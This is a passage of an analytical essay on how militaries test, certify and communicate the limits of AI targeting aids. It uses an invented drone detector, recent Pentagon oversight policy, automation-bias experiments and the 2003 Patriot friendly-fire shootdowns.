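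The Nimrod had a structured argument, a large body of evidence and an independent reviewer, but none of them helped. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the format itself makes this kind of failure more likely, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She recommended that they look for ways it is unsafe instead.

Eliminative argumentation, a method that Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University published in 2015, builds this search into the case. Reviewers list their doubts about a claim, and confidence in the claim grows only as they remove those doubts. They can record the result as a count, such as eight doubts removed out of ten. The count shows how many doubts remain, but it gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight, and a reviewer can get a perfect score by listing only four easy doubts and answering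 them all.

Who compiles the list therefore matters more than its format. The fielding authority could give a second team the same evidence, let the team do some flying of its own, and ask it for the strongest case against fielding. For the invented detector, that team would probably find the shortage of forest images within a day. The authority could also test its reviewers by hiding a few known errors in a practice case and counting how many they find. Neither precaution guarantees much if both teams share an assumption, as nearly everyone did about the Nimrod. But a team that gets credit for finding faults at least has a reason to question such assumptions.

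### Who does the checking

Each American military service has an operational test agency that does not answer to the office buying the system. For larger programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a post Congress created in 1983, supervises the testing. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, and approves test plans. The director's office also wrote the manual with the rules on independent test sets.

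In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46. He said a review had found duplicated and unnecessary work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. Some of the earlier work may well have been duplication, but AI adds to the necessary work because each retrained model needs new tests and someone has to read the results.

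According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would give DOT&E the added responsibility of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so testers could base their lists of doubts on recorded incidents rather than guesswork. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass Congress.

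A drone detector is probably too small a purchase to get the director's attention, so the check would fall to a service's test agency or a team inside the command. Such a team can be independent enough if its members' careers and contracts do not depend on what it finds, and if its findings reach the fielding authority without being edited by the programme office. It also needs access to the data and the software. QinetiQ met the first condition on paper, which is a reason for the authority to ask what its reviewers read and which tests they ran themselves.

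### What lawyers need from the testers

New weapons also go through legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since the 1970s.

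A lawyer reviewing a weapon must decide, among other things, whether its users can direct it at a particular military target. If the weapon has a learned component, the lawyer cannot decide this unless testers can predict how often it will pick the wrong thing, and under which conditions. A single accuracy figure would not be enough. In the invented quiet sector, the detector is 95 percent accurate, yet 495 of its 585 flags are false alarms. An analyst who reviews the flags can dismiss the false alarms. If the command connected the same detector to a weapon that fired without review, about five in six attacks would hit something other than an armoured vehicle, and it is hard to see how a lawyer could approve that.

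A detector that only flags images for an analyst may not count as a weapon, in which case nobody would be obliged to review it. The reasons for a review still apply if its flags lead to attacks. Lawyers traditionally review a design once, before the armed forces buy it, but developers may retrain a model every few months. A sensible rule would be to repeat the review when a new version is meant for new targets or conditions, or when its error rates fall outside the range the lawyers considered. The assurance case would give the lawyers those rates for each condition.

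### Ten projects under review

In October 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO asked ten services, agencies and commands about one project each, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the answers were more than a year old when they were published.

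Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A team that looks for risks should find some, so the four teams that had identified none are more worrying, though some of the projects were at an early stage.

Four officials said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six principles in a 2021 memorandum that include oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department has signalled it wants the tenets followed, but that they do not have the force of a department instruction. Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and the other three did not know. Under the framework by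 Kapusta and colleagues, those three projects would not yet have a complete case, however well their systems had scored.

GAO's staff chose the ten projects from at least 378, and they caution that the results do not generalise to the rest. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three uncertain answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The review did not measure how well any of the systems worked, so it is better evidence about the department's capacity for oversight. The division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the Air Force's respondent complained about commercial models with opaque data and algorithms, and that the Marine Corps' respondent said the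 department's responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified systems.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the vacancies. By 22 October it had done neither, NPR reports.

### Waivers and an overdue directive

The department's January 2026 memorandum on AI listed testing among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, which are rules the department made itself rather than laws passed by Congress. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production, because the law requires it. But it could presumably waive most of the rules that would apply to a small project such as the invented detector, including the manual's requirement for an independent test set.

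Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is also non-statutory. The department first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that its procedures ensure that such weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow people to stop them and resist an enemy's manipulation. The 2023 version calls for realistic developmental and operational testing, and for new tests if learning changes how a system operates. It also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

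It is hard to tell how much this review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through it, which could mean that no weapon had qualified or that officials had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still largely unwilling to discuss which weapons the directive has covered. The invented detector would not need the senior review because a person chooses every target. That could change if officials treated a kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that doing so would require a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

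On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, to be reviewed every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The deadline was 3 September, but no new directive appears to have been made public by early December, so its testing requirements are not known outside the government.

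The memorandum requires the new directive to be consistent with a policy under which AI systems must be reliable, robust and controllable, and must go through testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It defines robustness to include maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. That is a demanding standard for a learned system, and the detector's 75 percent in snow would clearly fail it. But the memorandum sets no pass marks and does not specify how independent the testers must be.

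It also required the defence secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods to White House officials within 120 days. This partly answers Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that the memorandum named no office to do the assurance work. But writing standard methods is a much smaller job than applying them, and a planned AI test range depends on money that Congress has not yet provided.

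The Senate committee's draft would write the existing review process into law, along with criteria for testing. If Congress passed it, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive those requirements, because it can waive only non-statutory ones.

### Speed against testing

The administration argues that delay is itself dangerous. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption while competitors fielded AI with little regard for human oversight. In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth complained of committee cycles that take months or years. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The White House's press summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, presents the memorandum as a way to get the most reliable systems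 to troops quickly while keeping commanders accountable for their use.

This argument has some merit. If the old version of a detector has stopped working, waiting a month for approval of a retrained one can do more harm than the new version's faults would. GAO's findings also show that oversight can be both slow and useless. Officials from four parts of the department said that in the months when the council did not meet, they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with, and the gap in meetings did not make anyone safer.

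Gallego objects that hasty fielding could do the United States more harm than good. If an inadequately tested weapon killed allied troops or civilians in a host country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An adversary who understood this would have a reason to trick such a weapon into causing an incident. Gallego also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the effects of a new directive. The argument is speculative, since Gallego cites no case in the letter of a country closing its bases over an AI error, but the incentive is real, and the damage would last much longer than a few weeks' delay.

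The two sides are partly talking about different delays. Some of the time is spent waiting for committees to meet or repeating a test for another office, and a shared assurance case could save much of that time without losing any evidence. The rest is spent finding out whether the system works. In the invented example, the 20 live passes over snow take two days at ten a day. If the Barrier Removal Board had waived them, the fielding authority's only figure for snow would have been the simulator's 95 percent.

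A waiver may still be right in an emergency, for instance if the old detector has stopped working and the snow trials cannot start for two weeks. The assurance case should then list the snow claim as untested and record which official accepted the gap and the date by which the trials will take place.

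## Telling the commander what the system can be relied on for

A commander will seldom have time to read a system's assurance case. If the northern command receives only the invented detector's pooled detection rate of 94 percent, its commander will not know that the detector failed in snow, and the snow tests will have been of no use.

### A one-page statement

The results that matter for a mission fit on one page. Suppose the fielding authority has accepted the detector for bare fields only, and a commander is about to use it in the quiet sector, where about 1 percent of images show a vehicle.

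| Line | Statement for the quiet sector (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Task | Flags daylight drone images that may show an armoured vehicle, for an analyst to check. It cannot establish whose vehicle it is or whether anyone is inside |
| Tested conditions | Bare fields in the northern region, October to March, with the present camera at 500 to 1,500 metres and the vehicle at least half in view |
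| Detection rate | About 95 in 100 vehicles (probably between 91 and 98) |
| Wrong flags | Expect about 40 flags per 1,000 images. About three in four will be wrong |
| Do not rely on it in | Snow: missed 5 of 20 vehicles, false alarms never tested. Forest: too many false alarms, detection rate uncertain. Night, fog, falling snow, decoys: never tested |
| Signs of failure | Another source reports armour that the detector did not flag; fewer than 20 or more than 80 flags per 1,000 images; a drift alarm |
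| Fallback | Analysts search every image without the flags |
| Expiry | 31 March, or at once if the model, the camera or the enemy's camouflage changes |
| Report errors to | The duty officer of the test team, by name and telephone number, with the image, time and place |

The task line includes a reminder to analysts that a correct flag does not make a vehicle a lawful target. A crew can check most of the tested conditions, but it cannot check whether a vehicle it has not found is at least half in view, so a field without flags may still have a tank behind a hedge.

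The range beside the detection rate is a 95 percent confidence interval, adjusted because images from the same flight are similar. Its lower end is the safer figure for planning. If there are 100 vehicles, the commander should allow for the system missing nine of them instead of five.

The share of wrong flags depends on how common vehicles are, so each sector needs its own figure. In the busy sector, about one flag in nine would be wrong. In the quiet sector, about six in ten would be wrong if vehicles appeared in 2 percent of images, and nearly nine in ten if they appeared in half a percent.

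The exclusions separate conditions in which the detector has failed from those in which nobody has tested it. A commander can plan to some extent around a detector that misses roughly one vehicle in four in snow, but its detection rate at night is unknown because nobody has tested it then.

The number of flags is the easiest sign of failure to watch, but it is a poor indicator of missed vehicles. Only nine or ten of the 40 flags per 1,000 images are correct, so a detector that had stopped finding vehicles would still raise about 30. A report of armour that the detector did not flag is much better evidence that it is missing vehicles.

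If the fallback is for analysts to search the images themselves, 1,000 images at 20 seconds each take about five and a half hours of work, so a command without spare analysts has no real fallback. The duty officer's name belongs next to the expiry line, because crews are often the first to see new camouflage and need to know whom to tell.

A buyer could ask for a draft of this page before signing a contract. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for certification at that stage so that the military and Congress share an account of where a system can be trusted and where it will probably fail.

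### Whether people use such information well

People can misuse a good statement of what the system can be relied on for by accepting output they should have questioned (automation bias) or rejecting output they should have used (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by shape, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most of their answers, they received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

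People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Changing an answer could be the right choice, since the advice was often correct. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

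The experiment's closest equivalent to a one-page statement was its description of the adviser's testing. Calling the AI extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points, and it mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the comparison group. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting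 for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Military education may explain the gap, but the study cannot establish this. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, most were men, and they took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

The two groups hardly differed in algorithm aversion. By the study's count, both failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds. This figure is probably far too high because it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that these cases were not excluded. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

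The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. This shows that cadets believe what they read about testing, so a statement that exaggerated the testing would mislead them. Kahn and colleagues interpret the result as well-calibrated trust. It might be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

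Neither experiment can predict behaviour in combat. Survey participants lose nothing by misidentifying an aircraft, while a real crew may be exhausted, under fire and under orders about when to trust the machine. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which would be unusual for a fielded system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

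The experiments also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. An analyst makes this error by overlooking a tank in an image because the system didn't flag it. Experience may not prevent such errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

The northern command could test its statement by giving half its analysts the full page and the other half only the 94 percent figure. It could then show both groups the same images of fields and snow and compare how often each group relied on the detector in snow.

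### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system worked under the pressures that surveys leave out. On the first weekend of the war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's electronic identification request, most likely because of a power failure that its crew did not know about.

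The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training focused on generic threats and gave little attention to recognising false alarms. By the British account, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

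Later in the war, Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a unit shot it down, killing the pilot. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had by then introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control.

Patriot's record also shows how much an error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. Patriot units shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against their own side.

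Hawley, an Army psychologist who investigated the shootdowns, found that a series of operational tests before the war had revealed misclassifications. The findings did not make it into operators' training or procedures. Users either never heard about the problem or did little about it.

The British inquiry's 12 recommendations included further research into failures of the Tornado's identification equipment and closer coordination of airspace. The commander who reviewed them added that controllers should check each aircraft's identification signal after take-off. The US Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions. It also asked for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", in a passage that Hawley quotes. The Army's inquiry had criticised the existing training as "rote drills".

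Giving operators more control helps little if they lack the skill or information to use it. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's view that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The problem persisted after the inquiries. Hawley's team found that a unit preparing to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 had completed its training events without reaching the performance objectives. Conditions like those that led to the shootdowns were still common during the test.

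Teaching crews to distrust their equipment would not have been a safe remedy. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Patriot with Aegis, concludes that an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into the way its people work.

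### Confidence scores on the screen

Many systems display a confidence score with each output, such as "90 percent" beside a flagged tank. Testers can check whether these scores are calibrated by grouping flags with similar scores and comparing the share that were right with the score. If 74 of 100 independent flags with scores near 90 percent are right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 64 to 82 percent, so the score is too high. Testers can repeat this for each band of scores and correct the scores displayed.

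The correction may fail when conditions change, even if vehicles look the same. Suppose testers calibrated the detector's scores on images, half of which showed a vehicle. On those images, a score of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1 that the flag is right. In the quiet sector, the odds that any image shows a vehicle are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds that the flag is right fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent.

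| Displayed score (invented example) | True chance in the quiet sector | True chance in the busy sector |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 4% | 50% |
| 90% | 8% | 69% |
| 99% | 50% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 99.6% |

In the quiet sector, a flag marked 99 percent is as likely to be wrong as right. Software can correct for this if someone supplies a reasonable estimate of how common vehicles are there. The same correction doesn't work for snow, because the images look different. In snow, the screen should replace the score with a notice that the detector failed its test in those conditions.

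Too many notices would bring back the original problem. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, and one unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. The run-time monitor proposed for the detector flags 5 percent of ordinary images, so it could interrupt analysts 500 times in 10,000 ordinary images. It would be better to send flagged images to a separate queue without an alert and warn the crew once if the ground has changed.

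### Letting users see the system fail

Analysts who practise on ordinary images may rarely see the detector make a mistake. If its detection rate is 95 percent, an analyst who looks at 20 independent images of vehicles has a 36 percent chance of seeing no misses. Trainers should therefore add known failures, such as frosted tanks that the detector missed and tractors that it flagged. Analysts should decide whether to accept each output before they see the correct answer. They also need to know that the exercise contains more failures than a real sortie, or they may learn to distrust every output.

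Trainers should record how many wrong outputs each analyst accepts and how many right ones the analyst rejects. They need both figures because an analyst who rejects every output will never accept a wrong one.

In operations, the software should log each time an analyst dismisses a flag or marks a vehicle that the detector missed, along with the time taken. The commander can compare this log with the one-page statement. In the quiet sector, analysts should dismiss about 300 of every 400 flags. An analyst who dismisses only 150 is probably accepting false alarms, and one who dismisses 398 is probably dismissing flags without checking them. To find out who was right, someone has to check a random sample, including cases where the analyst agreed with the detector. Analysts must also be able to overrule the detector without being punished, or the log will soon show only agreement.

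Researchers are still working out how to measure whether people's trust in a system matches its trustworthiness. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the system, from the trust people develop in it. In 2023, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (Carnegie Mellon University, *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*). It aims to develop methods for ensuring that AI systems are trustworthy, in a field with no established standards for measuring calibrated trust.

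In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in tabletop exercises, mock battles and simulations, and created a questionnaire about trust in AI weapons. They also recorded soldiers in a live exercise, then reproduced its terrain, controls and systems in a virtual environment for an experiment. Such environments are a promising way to study rare failures because researchers can repeat a simulated failure as often as they like. The questionnaire measures only how much soldiers trust a weapon. To judge whether that trust is calibrated, researchers also need to know how often the weapon is right and what soldiers do when it is wrong.

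### Rules set before the mission

A commander with a minute to decide cannot weigh confidence intervals and lists of exclusions. Janssens and Middeldorp argue that commanders cannot review a model's outputs in real time, so they need to be able to trust those outputs blindly, which requires better evidence before purchase. But even excellent evidence has limits, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust their system almost blindly.

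Commanders can instead make most of these judgments beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues describe mission command, in which leaders set the intent, the acceptable risk and the constraints, then trust subordinates to act within them. The commander's staff could turn much of the statement about the detector into such constraints.

| Caveat (invented example) | Rule of use |
|---|---|
| The detector failed in snow | Software hides its flags once the crew reports snow on the ground, and analysts search those images |
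| It raises too many false alarms in forest | Software hides flags inside forest boundaries on the map |
| Three in four flags are wrong | Nobody requests a strike until a second source has confirmed the target |
| About one vehicle in 20 goes unflagged | Nobody reports a field as clear because the detector raised no flags |
| The evidence expires on 31 March | The detector will not start after that date unless the fielding authority renews the claim |

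Some caveats, such as the one about decoys, cannot become rules because crews may not recognise the condition. A rule can also do harm in unforeseen circumstances. If so many images show snow that analysts cannot search them all, using the system's flags, which find three vehicles in four, may be better than leaving images unsearched. A named officer should be able to suspend the rule in such a case, with the reason on record.

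The rules also need testing. The Patriot crew followed its rules of engagement, and the British inquiry listed those rules among the factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss. Before a mission, the northern command could apply its proposed rules to recordings of earlier sorties and count the real vehicles the rules would have hidden from analysts and the wrong attacks they would have prevented.
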